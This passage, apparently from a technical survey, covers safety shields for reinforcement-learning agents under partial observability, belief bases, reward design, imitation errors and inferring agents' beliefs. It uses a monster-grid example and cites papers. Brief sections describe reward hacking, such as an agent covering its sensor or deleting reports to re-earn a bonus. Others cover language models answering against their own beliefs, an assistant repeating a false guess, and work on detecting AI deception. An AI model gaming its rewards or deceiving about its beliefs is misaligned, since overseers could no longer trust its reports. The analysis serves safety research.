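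Designers often don't know exactly what an agent's actions do. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) estimate the effects from samples, for agents that can see the full state. For each action, they compute a set of probability distributions over outcomes that contains the true distribution with high confidence. The designer sets a limit on the probability of ever violating a safety condition, and the shield enforces that limit even under the worst distributions in these sets.

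The limit applies to the total risk over the whole episode. Suppose the remaining limit is 2%, and an action leads with probability at most 0.1 to a state where the risk cannot be reduced below 20%, and otherwise to a state with no unavoidable risk. The action uses 0.1 × 20% = 2%, so the shield permits it, but if the agent reaches the state with no unavoidable risk, it may take no further risks. Limiting the total prevents many small risks from adding up to a large one, which can happen when the threshold applies to each move separately. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, the shield permits exactly the policies that are safe for every distribution in the sets. In their experiments, shields that used only the most likely estimate sometimes let the agent exceed the safety limit.

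### Two monsters where the agent assumes one

The earlier example, with monsters at (1,3) and (3,1), shows how a false background assumption affects the shield. The agent assumes that there is only one monster, and is at (2,1) with the base {pos₂₁, ¬s₁₁, s₁₂, s₂₁}.

| Move from (2,1) | State found by the solver | Shield | Actual content of the cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to (2,2) | monster at (2,2) | blocks | free |
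| Right to (3,1) | none | permits | monster |
| Left to (1,1) | none | permits | free |

A single monster at (3,1) could not cause the smell at (1,2), so the solver finds no state with a monster there. The shield blocks the centre, which is free, and lets the agent walk into (3,1).

A second failure occurs when the observations contradict the assumption. Suppose the monsters are at (1,3) and (3,2), and the agent visits (1,2), returns through (1,1), and then visits (2,1) and (2,2).

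| Cell visited | Observation | Monster cells left open if there is one monster |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | no smell | (1,3), (2,2), (2,3), (3,1), (3,2) |
| (1,2) | smell | (1,3), (2,2) |
| (2,1) | no smell | (1,3) |
| (2,2) | smell | none |

The shield correctly lets the agent enter the centre. The smell there comes from the monster at (3,2), but the agent has already concluded that the only monster is at (1,3), which is too far away to cause it. No state now satisfies both the base and the background assumptions, so every move counts as believed safe and the shield permits them all, including the fatal step Right to (3,2).

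### Testing for consistency first

The shield formulas of Engesser and colleagues do not protect against this. A designer can add the condition ¬□⊥ to the formula for every move, where ⊥ is always false. This condition is true exactly when at least one state satisfies both the base and the background assumptions. It is a subjective formula, so the agent can evaluate it, and doing so requires one more solver call per step.

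With this condition, the agent in the centre would wait instead of choosing at random between safe and fatal cells. To reach the goal, it needs fallback assumptions. Suppose it switches to "there are one or two monsters". Its four observations then leave two possibilities, monsters at (1,3) and (2,3) or monsters at (1,3) and (3,2). It knows that (3,1) is free, goes there through (2,1), and notices a smell, which only a monster at (3,2) can explain. It can then return to the centre and reach the goal through (2,3).

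The consistency check does not prevent the first failure, because a single monster in the centre is consistent with everything the agent observed. The agent would have survived only if it had started with weaker assumptions. If it allows for two monsters, six placements fit its observations, and the shield blocks (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1). The agent then survives but never reaches the goal. It would also get stuck if there really were a single monster in the centre, even though an agent that assumed one monster would then have a safe route.

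### Checking beyond the next step

Checking the next cell is enough in this grid because the agent can always wait safely. In other environments, a step can be harmless in itself and still lead to a dead end.

Suppose the agent's battery lasts six steps, including steps spent waiting, and the agent fails if the battery runs out anywhere but at the goal. The agent smells nothing at (1,1), goes Up, and smells nothing at (1,2). The monster must then be at (2,3), (3,1) or (3,2), so the centre is free, and a check of the next cell permits a step Right. If the agent smells the monster at the centre, the monster is at (2,3) or (3,2). To find out which, the agent must use two of its four remaining steps to go to (1,3) or (3,1). It can reach the goal with the last two only if the monster is not in the cell between it and the goal. The agent may therefore run out of power before reaching the goal,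 although it has never entered a cell without knowing that it was free.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, construct shields that exclude such steps. Their shields use the belief support, the set of hidden states that have a probability above zero given the agent's history. If the support is B and the agent takes action a and observes o, the new support is

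B′ = {σ′ : t(σ, a, σ′) > 0 for some σ in B, and o is possible in σ′}.

The update combines elimination with movement. It needs only a list of which transitions and observations are possible, not their exact probabilities. A program can also update the support when the monster moves, whereas old smell reports in a belief base would become unreliable. But if the model is wrong, the new support can be empty, so this kind of shield also needs a consistency check.

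A belief support is winning if some policy starting from it reaches the goal with probability 1 and enters a bad state with probability 0. The shield permits an action only if the resulting support is winning whatever the agent observes next. If the agent were at (1,2) with five battery steps left, the shield would permit only Up. If the agent then smells something at (1,3), the monster is at (2,3), and the remaining four steps are just enough to reach the goal through the centre and (3,2).

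Carr and colleagues point out that a shield built only to avoid bad states may block every action at some point. Including the goal in the shield's specification keeps the agent out of dead ends, but the agent could still wander forever between safe cells without reaching the goal. They prove that it reaches the goal with probability 1 if its policy is fair, meaning that in any situation that recurs infinitely often, it takes every permitted action infinitely often. The proof does not limit how long this may take.

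If the shield only has to avoid unsafe states, the designer's model can include transitions that cannot happen, as long as it includes every transition that can. The extra transitions only enlarge the belief supports and make the shield more cautious. If the shield must also keep the goal reachable, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because an imaginary one could make a dead end look like a route to the goal.

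Carr and colleagues also gave a learner the belief support as an extra observation, without a shield. This helped it learn, but it still made unsafe choices, because the support summarises what has happened and not what an action could lead to.

### Building a shield from parts

Looking ahead takes a lot of computation. A POMDP with n hidden states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty belief supports, and deciding whether a winning policy exists takes exponential time in the worst case. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) therefore divides the environment into overlapping parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a shield for each. Each part includes the states just beyond its border, so its shield can check steps that leave the part. The combined shield permits an action only if all the partial shields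 do.

The combined shield provably never lets the agent enter a bad state, provided the parts cover the whole environment and all its starting states. The proof does not guarantee that the partial shields always have a permitted action in common.

In a maze with 257 states, computing the shield in parts took 1,504 seconds, compared with 6,314 for computing it as a whole. In a maze with 401 states, computing it in parts took 1,605 seconds, while computing it as a whole had not finished after 100,000 seconds. Where Carr and colleagues give the number of states, the largest environment they could shield in parts had between about 1.6 and 5 times as many states as the largest they could shield as a whole. This is a smaller gain than they claim when they say that their method handles environments two orders of magnitude larger than earlier ones.

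The shields prevented all violations in their experiments, during and after training:

| | Violations during training | Violations after training | Successful runs during training | Successful runs after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 | 25% | 40% |
| Single shield | 0 | 0 | 90% | 95% |
| Shield built from parts | 0 | 0 | 75% | 95% |

These are averages, and they depend on an accurate model. According to the paper, a shielded agent may violate the specification if the model's possible transitions differ from the real ones.

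### When perception makes mistakes

A camera with a trained classifier may occasionally give almost any output in almost any state. A belief support then rules out very few states, since it includes a state with probability 0.0001 as well as one with probability 0.49. For example, if the agent's nose is wrong once in a thousand steps, a shield that requires certainty keeps the agent at the start.

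In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) permit an action if it is safe with high enough probability. They assume the effects of actions are known, and use labelled data to estimate how often the classifier gives each output in each state. Because the data are finite, they compute a confidence interval for each of these probabilities instead of a single number.

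The agent's history then leads to a set of probability distributions over hidden states. The exact set is too complicated to compute at each step, so the program uses linear programming to find a simpler set, called the belief envelope, that contains it. The designer supplies an original shield, made for an agent that could see the hidden state. The new shield permits an action if, under every distribution in the envelope, the original shield would permit it with probability at least β.

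Their worked example can be put in terms of a single cell. Suppose the agent believes that the cell is free with probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A detector reports "free" with probability 0.7 to 0.9 if the cell is free, and 0.2 to 0.4 if it is not. After such a report, the lowest probability that the cell is free is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is about 0.87. With β = 0.7, the shield blocks the move. A shield that used the midpoint of each interval would calculate 0.73 and permit it.

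Scarbro and Mangal tested five shields on four simulated tasks, with 200 runs per condition. A run failed if it reached an unsafe state and got stuck if the shield blocked every action. The table gives results for two of the tasks. In one, an aircraft uses a camera to follow a runway. The other is a grid with obstacles in which 50 states produce only three observations. Each shield's results are shown at the threshold that gave the fewest failures.

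| Shield | Runway: failed | Runway: stuck | Runway: completed | Obstacles: failed | Obstacles: stuck | Obstacles: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief envelope | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% | 6% | 80% | 14% |
| Sampled distributions | 26.5% | 26.5% | 47% | 8% | 86% | 6% |
| Single distribution | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% | 16% | 52% | 32% |

The belief envelope led to fewer failures than a single distribution, but it also completed fewer than half as many runs on the obstacle task. It had slightly fewer failures than sampled distributions, but the difference is within the statistical error, which is about three percentage points for each failure rate on the runway task. One of the other two shields usually completed the most runs on these tasks.

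The belief-support shield did worse. On the runway task, no belief support was winning, so the shield blocked almost every run from the first step. On the obstacle task, 98–99% of runs got stuck. In a third task, balancing a pole on a cart, the belief envelope was impractical to compute, but the other four shields completed 97–99% of runs. Each observation in that task nearly identifies the state. The fourth task, a larger grid with limited fuel, was too large for the belief-envelope and belief-support shields.

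The belief envelope guarantees, with a confidence chosen by the designer, that the data are good enough for the agent to stay safe for H steps with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. γ is the lowest probability that an action approved by the original shield keeps the agent in the safe region, and it was 1 in all four tasks. Over the 20 steps of the runway task, a threshold of β = 0.95 guarantees only a 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, probability of staying safe. In the tests, 66% of runs at this threshold avoided failure.

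The intervals describe the classifier's errors in each state separately, so they remain valid if a new policy visits some states more often. But the guarantee no longer applies if a change in lighting makes the classifier err more often than the intervals allow.

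## Training a learner whose state is its belief base

A shield can use the agent's belief base even if the learner chooses actions based on something else, such as the latest observation or a neural network's memory. Engesser and colleagues give the belief base to the learner too, which estimates the value of each action from the formulas in the base. The learner therefore treats two histories alike if they leave it with the same base.

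### Describing a POMDP with formulas

The model is called a belief-base POMDP. The designer lists finitely many atoms, including facts such as m₁₂ and explicit beliefs such as △s₁₁. A hidden state gives each atom a truth value, so it contains the agent's beliefs as well as the facts. In each hidden state, the agent observes its own belief base with probability 1. Sensing happens earlier, when an action writes a report into the base.

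The wumpus grid has seven atoms per cell. Three are facts (the agent is there, a monster is there, the cell smells), and the other four are explicit beliefs, one for each of these facts and one for the absence of a smell. The 3 by 3 grid therefore needs 63 atoms, and most of the 2⁶³ combinations of truth values can never occur.

For each action and each atom, the designer writes a formula. After the action, the atom has the truth value that the formula had before it. The move Right includes these four rules:

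- pos₂₁ takes the value of pos₁₁.
- △pos₂₁ takes the value of pos₁₁.
- △s₂₁ takes the value of △s₂₁ ∨ (pos₁₁ ∧ s₂₁).
- △¬s₂₁ takes the value of △¬s₂₁ ∨ (pos₁₁ ∧ ¬s₂₁).

An atom without a formula keeps its value. The last two rules are for an agent whose nose always works and who never forgets a report. For the agent with the broken nose, the designer would leave △s₂₁ unchanged and give △¬s₂₁ the value of △¬s₂₁ ∨ pos₁₁. The formulas may also contain □. For example, an action that gives △m₂₂ the value of △m₂₂ ∨ □m₂₂ makes the agent store a conclusion it could already draw. Some actions change only beliefs, as when one agent convinces another that it is sunny outside.

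Because actions have deterministic effects, only the initial state is random. The program of Engesser and colleagues samples this state uniformly from all truth assignments that satisfy a formula, so the choice of formula affects the probabilities. Their list of background assumptions and their printed conditions both allow a cell to smell without a monster next to it. Taken literally, the printed conditions allow 2⁷ = 128 initial states with a single monster in the corner (1,3), which has two neighbours, but only 2⁵ = 32 with the monster in the centre, which has four. The monster would then be four times as likely to be in that corner as in the centre. To make all placements equally likely, the designer has to add the condition that only cells next to the monster smell.

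A reward rule has four parts, (φ, a, φ′, ρ). The agent receives ρ for action a if φ was true before the action and φ′ is true after it. If several rules apply, their rewards add up. For the grid, one set of rules gives a reward of 1 when pos₃₃ becomes true, and another gives −1 when the agent and a monster are in the same cell. If φ and φ′ are subjective formulas, the agent can compute the reward itself.

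### When the base can replace the history

Q-learning, the method used here, assumes the Markov property, which means that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. Hidden states have this property by definition, but belief bases may not, because what happens next depends on facts outside the base.

In the grid they do have it. Let μ be a placement of the monsters and h the agent's history. By Bayes' rule,

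P(μ | h) ∝ P(μ) × P(observations in h | μ, actions in h).

The agent's choices add no evidence, because its base contains every report that influenced them. The second factor is 1 if μ fits every smell report and leaves every visited cell free, and 0 otherwise. The base records every report, and therefore every visited cell, so it determines the probability of each placement. These probabilities and the agent's position, which is also in the base, determine how likely each next base is.

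Engesser and colleagues point out that the argument relies on the agent's information only growing. If the agent kept only its latest smell report, it would lose its report from (2,1) on the way to (1,2), and its base would no longer have the Markov property. The property would also fail if the monster moved, because the base does not record how old a report is.

A noisy nose causes a different problem, because the base doesn't record how many times the agent has taken the same reading. Suppose each reading is correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others. After one reading of no smell at the starting square, the probability that the monster is at (1,2) is 2.1%. After two such readings it is about 0.25%, but the base is {pos₁₁, ¬s₁₁} in both cases. Q-learning would average over the two histories, weighted by how often each occurred in training, so its estimate would depend on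 how the agent explored.

*ECHO* (2026) studies language models that gather information over several turns. It proves a more general result for what it calls epistemic decision processes. At least one optimal policy depends on the history only through the observable state of the task, the probability distribution over the hidden variable, and the time. A belief base can therefore replace the history if it determines all three. In the grid, the time matters only if episodes have a deadline.

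### The learning loop

The learner keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each belief base s and action a. The entry estimates the expected discounted return if the agent takes a at s and acts as well as it can afterwards. All entries start at 0. In each episode, the program does the following:

1. It samples a hidden state and gives the agent the belief base.
2. It picks a random action with probability 0.1, and otherwise the action with the highest entry for the current base.
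3. It computes the next hidden state and the reward, and stores the old base, the action, the reward and the new base.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the episode ends or the agent has taken 100 steps.
5. It updates the table using every transition stored since training began.

The new value of Q(s, a) is the average of

r + 0.95 × max Q(s′, a′)

over all stored transitions that start with s and a, where r is the reward, s′ is the next base and the maximum is over the actions a′. Ordinary Q-learning adjusts an entry slightly after each transition and then discards the transition. Keeping them all makes better use of each episode, which matters when the same placement seldom comes up twice.

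The update has no special case for the end of an episode. Engesser and colleagues assume that the base determines whether the episode is over, so that nothing follows a final base and its entries stay at 0. The atoms they list do not ensure this. Suppose the agent goes Up from a smelly start in the small grid. If the monster is at (1,2), the agent dies with the base {pos₁₂, s₁₁, ¬s₁₂}, because the monster's own cell does not smell. If the monster is at (2,1), the agent survives with the same base and can reach the goal in three more moves.

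The update would then credit the fatal move with the survivor's future reward. The estimate for going Up would rise from its correct value of about −0.07 to about 0.36, and the agent would learn to risk going Up. An extra atom for "the agent believes it is dead", or a separate rule for final transitions, would prevent this. It is unclear from the published description whether the program has either safeguard. If it has neither, the error would affect only the variants without a shield and would exaggerate the benefit of shielding.

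### What the experiment found

Engesser and colleagues trained four variants on a 7 by 7 grid with two monsters: a plain learner, one with an extra reward, one with the shield, and one with both. The extra reward was 0.01 each time the agent first noticed a smell in a cell, to encourage it to move around. They trained each variant ten times for about 30,000 episodes, so each of the 1,081 placements came up about 28 times on average. They tested every 200th policy on 100 separately sampled initial states.

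They report the results as learning curves, without a table of values. All four variants learned to reach the goal in most episodes. The shielded agents never died in training or in the tests, but needed more steps to reach the goal. The extra reward also raised the success rate and lowered the death rate, but by less than the shield did. The shield alone had the highest utility (success rate minus death rate). Adding the extra reward to the shield lowered utility slightly and saved a few steps.

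A shielded agent can succeed in at most 990 of the 1,081 placements, or about 92%, because in the other 91 the agent never leaves the start, which has a monster next to it. The goal is physically out of reach in only two placements, those where the monsters occupy both neighbours of the start or both neighbours of the goal.

The shield probably helps so much because the table does not generalise. {pos₁₂, ¬s₁₁, s₁₂} and {pos₁₂, ¬s₁₁, s₁₂, ¬s₁₃} are separate rows, and a plain learner has to find out for each row whether stepping Right is dangerous, sometimes by dying. The shield derives this from the rules, even for a belief base that has never occurred.

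The step counts include only successful episodes, which makes them hard to compare. A shielded agent that succeeds on difficult placements, where a plain learner would have died, has a longer average route even if it is no slower on the easy ones. Small differences in the other measures could be due to chance, since a success rate near 80% on 100 initial states has a standard error of four percentage points. Averaging over ten runs reduces this error only if the runs use different test sets.

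All four variants use the belief base as their state, so the experiment measures the effect of the shield and the extra reward. It does not compare belief bases with other kinds of memory, such as the recurrent networks often used in reinforcement learning under partial observation. It covers a single toy world with deterministic actions, truthful smell reports, and background assumptions that its designers wrote by hand. A larger problem would have too many belief bases for a table. Engesser and colleagues plan to replace the table with a neural network and to let the agent learn when to forget a report or store a conclusion.

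### Later results from the EpiRL project

The experiment is part of EpiRL, a French project to combine reinforcement learning with planning that takes beliefs into account. According to Baelde's *Epistemic Reinforcement Learning*, the project began in February 2023 and lasts 48 months. It has a grant of about 506,000 euros, and one of its aims is to build a chatbot that corrects false claims about environmental issues.

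A second result from the project is a way to describe a policy so that a person can understand it. *Post-Hoc Interpretation of POMDP Policies* (Laforest, Buffet and colleagues, 2025) rewrites a policy computed by a standard solver as a function of what it calls epistemic features, which are probabilities such as "the probability that the monster is at (1,2)".

Their running example can be described with two switches, x and y. The agent earns a reward at every step that ends with both switches in the same position. It cannot see the switches, but it can check whether their positions match, and it can flip x. At first all four combinations are equally likely.

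| What the agent has learned | Probability that x is on | Probability that both are on | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing yet | 1/2 | 1/4 | check |
| the positions differ | 1/2 | 0 | flip x |
| the positions match | 1/2 | 1/2 | do nothing |

The probability that x and y are both on distinguishes the three cases, so a decision tree with two tests on that number can represent the whole policy. Neither the probability that x is on nor the probability that y is on distinguishes them.

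Laforest and colleagues tried this on wumpus grids, Minesweeper, Mastermind and a problem in which a rover samples rocks. Features that mention a single fact were enough to tell apart the situations that need different actions, except in 0.72% of the Mastermind problems, which needed features with two facts. The decision trees were about as small as finite-state controllers, a common compact form for such policies, and smaller on Minesweeper.

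Unlike the Q-learner of Engesser and colleagues, the agent needs a model of the environment, because it has to calculate these probabilities while it acts. So far the method only describes existing policies, but Laforest and colleagues name reinforcement learning on epistemic features as a long-term aim. Learning on features would address the weakness of the table, because a learner could apply what it had learned about one belief base to another with similar features.

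### Rewards on facts and rewards on beliefs

A simulator has to compute the hidden state anyway, so a training program can use it even though the agent cannot. In the grid experiment, the rewards for reaching the goal and for dying depend on the facts rather than on the agent's beliefs. The finished policy takes only the belief base as input, so it can run where nobody can see the hidden state.

Rewards based on facts measure what the designer ultimately cares about, but they give a lucky step into an unknown cell the same value as a step the agent knew to be safe. An agent that maximises its average reward over many episodes will accept a small enough risk of death to take a shorter route. Suppose a safe route to the goal takes 14 moves, and a shortcut takes 12 but begins with a cell that holds a monster with probability p. With a discount factor of 0.95, the safe route is worth 0.95¹³,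 or about 0.513, and the shortcut is worth (1 − p) × 0.95¹¹ − p, or about 0.569 − 1.569p. The agent should take the shortcut whenever p is below about 3.5%. Raising the penalty for dying from 1 to 10 would lower this limit to about 0.5%, and no finite penalty would lower it to zero.

The agent can compute rewards from its own beliefs even after deployment, but it may then earn them by believing something false. Suppose a designer wants the agent to stay in safe areas and rewards it for each new cell where it comes to believe that all neighbouring cells are free. If the agent can cover its nose, it never notices a smell and earns the reward right next to a monster. A contradictory belief base would also earn the reward. The designer can prevent this by adding the consistency condition ¬□⊥ to the reward rule, but that condition does not detect a covered nose.

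The extra reward in the experiment is also a reward on beliefs. For each cell, the rule (¬△s, a, △s, 0.01) gives the agent 0.01 when a smell report enters its belief base. Two monsters have at most eight neighbouring cells between them, so the agent can collect at most 0.08 per episode, too little to outweigh the reward for the goal. But this limit holds only if the agent never forgets. If it learned to manage its own belief base, as Engesser and colleagues intend, it could delete a smell report, notice the same smell again and collect the bonus repeatedly.

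The agent also gets the bonus only for smells, although a report of no smell can be just as informative. A more direct way to reward information is to make the reward depend on the agent's probability distribution over hidden states, for example by increasing the reward as the distribution's entropy falls. Mauricio Araya-López and colleagues introduced POMDPs with such rewards, called ρPOMDPs, in 2010. After a smell-free start in the small grid, five placements are equally likely, so the entropy is log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. If the agent goes Up, it notices a smell with probability 2/5, which leaves two placements (1 bit). Otherwise, three remain (1.58 bits). The expected entropy after the move is therefore about 1.35 bits, almost one bit lower than before.

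Entropy measures how certain the agent is, regardless of whether it is right. The agent that assumed one monster when there were two became certain that the monster was in the centre, and it would have received the highest possible reward for this mistake. During training, a designer can instead reward □m₂₂ ∧ m₂₂, which also requires the belief to be true. Computing this reward requires access to the hidden state, and it still rewards a true belief that the agent holds by luck.

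Experiments with language models suggest that beliefs and actions can both need correction. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) studies models that state their current belief while they gather evidence. When the models had sufficient evidence but answered wrongly, their stated belief excluded the true answer in 71 to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the training. In those cases the belief was already wrong, and a reward that depends only on the final answer does not show where the mistake arose. In one group of tasks, however, the models had gathered sufficient evidence in all 68 episodes that ended without an answer. A reward for correct beliefs alone would not have made them answer.

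It is also difficult to decide which moves deserve credit for a good result. If the training program gives every move in a successful episode the same credit, a lucky step into an unknown cell gains as much as the careful steps around it. *ECHO* proves that, for some problems, an episode's total return cannot distinguish decisions that look alike but need different credit because they rest on different beliefs. It recommends assigning credit turn by turn, which Q-learning on belief bases already does, since each pair of base and action has its own entry.

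### Critics that see the hidden state

Many learning methods train a policy, or actor, which chooses actions, together with a critic, which estimates how much reward to expect. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it led to less. The agent doesn't need the critic after training, so the critic can use the hidden state while the policy uses only the belief base.

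Giving the critic the monster's position reduces noise. With the safe strategy for the small grid, the agent reaches the goal in four moves if the monster is at (3,1) or (3,2), for a return of 0.857, and in six if it is at (1,3), (2,2) or (2,3), for a return of 0.774. A critic that has the monster's position predicts the right return for each placement, so the learner does not credit its first move with a higher return that came from an easy placement.

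It also introduces no bias if the critic's estimate V(σ) depends on the hidden state but not on the chosen action. The average change that V contributes to the policy in state σ is proportional to

V(σ) × Σ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) = V(σ) × ∇ Σ π(a | s) = 0,

where s is the belief base in σ, the sums run over all actions, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The last step holds because the probabilities of all actions always add up to 1.

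In practice, methods often replace the return from the rest of the episode with the critic's estimate for the next state, and the critic then needs the agent's beliefs as input. Suppose the monster is at (1,3) and the agent is at (1,2), where it notices a smell. If the agent has already visited (2,1) and found no smell there, it knows that the centre is free and reaches the goal in three moves. If it has not visited (2,1), it must first go back and check, which takes five moves in total. An ordinary POMDP has the same hidden state in both cases, because the agent and monster are in the same positions. A critic given only these positions predicts the same value for both cases, so it gives the agent no credit for having visited (2,1). In a belief-base POMDP, the hidden state includes the belief base, so a critic given the full hidden state can distinguish the two cases.

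The critic must also evaluate the agent's actual policy. At a smelly start, an agent that could see the monster would always reach the goal in four moves, for a return of 0.857. An agent that cannot see it can do no better than stay put, for a return of 0. A critic that assumed the best action for each hidden state would therefore overvalue smelly starts.

### Imitating an expert that can see the monster

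An expert that sees the hidden state can show a learner what to do, but the learner may draw the wrong conclusions from copying it. Consider an expert that sees the monster and takes these routes after a smell-free start in the small grid:

| Monster | Expert's route |
|---|---|
| (3,1) or (3,2) | Up, Right, Up, Right |
| (1,3) or (2,3) | Right, Up, Right, Up |
| (2,2) | Up, Up, Right, Right |

The learner has recordings of the expert's moves and smell reports but not of the monster's position. It predicts the expert's next move from the history and then makes that move. Suppose the monster is at (2,3). The learner first goes Up with probability 3/5, the frequency of that move in the recordings. If it does, it smells nothing at (1,2), goes Right as the expert always did in this situation, and notices a smell in the centre. In the recordings, this history occurred only when the monster was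 at (3,2), and the expert then went Up. The learner does the same, enters (2,3) and dies, although the recordings contain no deaths.

The smell reports left two possibilities, (2,3) and (3,2), each with probability ½. The learner ruled out (2,3) because the expert would not have started with Up if the monster had been there. But the learner itself chose Up without knowing where the monster was, so the choice was no evidence. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call such errors self-delusions. If θ is what the expert knows and the learner does not, a is the learner's action and o the observation that follows, the deluded learner uses

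P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The correct formula omits P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would choose a if it knew θ. The learner has to treat its own action as a causal intervention, which provides evidence about θ only through its effects.

Their simulation with five slot machines shows how strong the effect can be. The best machine pays out with probability 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert knows which machine is best and picks it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with 0.1. Suppose an imitator tries machine 3 and wins nothing. This should cut the odds that machine 3 rather than machine 1 is the best to a third. But the deluded imitator also multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.1 = 6, because the expert picks machine 3 more often when it is the best, so the failure doubles the odds. Ortega and colleagues print the results of three deluded imitators,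 each playing 20 rounds, and two of them ended up playing mostly a wrong machine. All three imitators that used the correct formula ended up playing mostly the best one.

They expect the same problem in language models, which learn to predict text written by people who had information missing from the model's input. In an imagined conversation, a fast-food assistant guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. When it predicts its next sentence, it treats its own guess as evidence about the menu, and it repeats the claim after the customer corrects it. The effect is small if the observations reveal most of what the expert knew.

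More data of the same kind does not help, because the learner's predictions about the expert are already accurate. Ortega and colleagues let the learner act during training, and at each step they ask the expert what it would do in the learner's situation. In the grid, the learner would sometimes move Up first and reach the centre when the monster is at (2,3), and the expert would then recommend Right. An established method called DAgger also collects the expert's advice in situations the learner reaches, but its purpose is to prevent small errors from taking the learner into situations the expert never met. As of 2021, the problem was still unsolved for cases where the expert is no longer available and the recordings omit what it knew.

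The correction gives the learner accurate beliefs but does not make imitation safe. In the centre, the corrected learner goes Up half the time and Right half the time, as the expert would on average, and it dies with probability ½. Guessing like this is acceptable with slot machines, because a wrong guess does little harm and the learner can try again in the next round. In the grid, the agent should go to (1,3) or (3,1) and find out by smell which cell holds the monster. It cannot learn this from an expert that sees the monster and so never needs to check.

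A shield would block both fatal guesses. The learner could also imitate an expert that acts only on the learner's own belief base, such as a program that follows the safe strategy. Such an expert shows when to gather information. Copying its choices cannot cause self-delusion, because they depend only on what the learner can see.

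## Finding out what a trained network believes

Engesser and colleagues' learner has a belief base because its designers gave it one. Most trained agents consist only of weights and activations, with no formula such as ¬m₁₂ stored anywhere. If a network of this kind moves Up from (1,1), the claim "it believes that (1,2) is free" needs some other content before anyone can test it. The logic of belief suggests some properties to look for:

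- Consistency: the agent does not believe both p and ¬p (axiom D).
- Closure: it believes what follows from its beliefs (axiom K).
- Truth: what it believes is true (axiom T). Knowledge requires this, but belief does not.
- Influence on action: it would act differently if it believed otherwise. No axiom requires this, but a belief without it has no effect on safety.

### Inferring beliefs from choices

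An observer who knows what an agent wants can infer its beliefs from its choices. Milch and Koller automate this inference in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions* (2000). Their probabilistic epistemic logic has formulas meaning "the agent assigns φ a probability of at least r". All agents start with the same probability distribution P and differ only in what they have observed. If E is the set of states that fit an agent's observations, the formula is true when P(φ | E) ≥ r.

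Milch and Koller connect an agent's beliefs to its choices with an influence diagram, a graph with nodes for chance events, decisions and utilities. Arrows into a decision node show what the agent has observed when it decides. A program computes the agent's best choice for every possible observation, starting with the last decision. It then treats these choices as chance events in a probability model, so an observer can enter a choice as evidence and ask what the agent believes.

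For example, suppose an observer sees the grid agent's first move but cannot smell anything. If the observer knows the agent is cautious, a step Up shows that the agent smelled nothing and believes both neighbouring cells are free. If the agent is equally likely to be cautious or a gambler that always moves, the probability that it moves is 5/7 + ½ × 2/7 = 6/7, and the probability that it both smells something and moves is ½ × 2/7 = 1/7. Given a move, the probability that it smelled something is therefore (1/7) / (6/7) = 1/6.

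The method assumes that the agent has coherent probabilities, never forgets and chooses rationally, so it cannot test any of these properties. If the agent makes a choice that no belief would justify, the observer learns only that some assumption is wrong.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a definition of belief that refers only to behaviour. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it, an agent believes φ if

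- it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and
- it would have acted differently if it had observed that φ is false.

If the agent with the broken nose goes Up, but would have gone Right if it had seen a monster at (1,2), then by this definition it believes that (1,2) is free, even if the monster is there. An agent that goes Up whatever it sees has no belief about the cell. The definition directly tests influence on action, but it misses any belief that doesn't affect the current choice.

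An agent can believe something without being certain of it. In an example from Sahbane and colleagues, a player is strong with probability 0.9 and can defend or retreat, and an opponent wants to attack only if the player is weak. In equilibrium, the player always defends, and the opponent attacks only after a retreat. When the player is weak, the opponent therefore doesn't attack. It would have done the same if it had observed that the player was strong, but would have attacked if it had observed that the player was weak. So the opponent falsely believes that the player is strong, although its evidence gives this a probability of only 0.9.

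Beliefs defined this way are not closed under conjunction. In the lottery described earlier, someone who buys no ticket acts as though they had observed that ticket 1 will lose, and would have bought it if they had observed that it will win. The same is true of every other ticket. But observing that some ticket will win would change nothing, because they already know this. So by this definition, they believe of each ticket that it will lose, but they do not believe that all the tickets will lose.

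A trained network may also have no input through which it could observe φ, so testing the second condition can require training another version with such an input. Sahbane and colleagues avoid this problem by using two one-step games, in which a program can check every case. They use the definition in a shield that rejects deceptive policies during training.

### The same choices from different beliefs

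We cannot separate what an agent believes from what it wants by looking at its behaviour alone. Suppose an agent starts in a smelly square and can only go Up or stay, where staying is worth 0. Going Up leads to the goal if (1,2) is free and to death otherwise.

| Belief that (1,2) is free | Value of the goal | Value of death | Expected value of Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 3 | −0.3 | 0.25 |
| 1/2 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
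| 5/6 | 0.6 | −1.5 | 0.25 |

All three agents go Up. The agent in the top row does so although it thinks the monster is probably there.

Adding more actions does not help. An agent with probabilities P and utilities u gives action a the expected value Σ P(σ) u(a, σ). If P′ is any other distribution that gives every hidden state σ a positive probability, an agent with probabilities P′ and utilities u(a, σ) P(σ)/P′(σ) gives each action the same expected value as the first agent does. The two agents therefore make the same choices.

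An observer can infer an agent's beliefs from its choices only by assuming something about its goals. For example, if a coin is worth the same to the agent wherever the monster is, its choice between "a coin if (1,2) is free" and "a coin if it is not" shows which it considers more likely. Leonard Savage proved that preferences satisfying certain rationality axioms determine a unique set of probabilities. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that an observer may be able to assign such probabilities even to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing.

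### Recovering a world model from a capable agent

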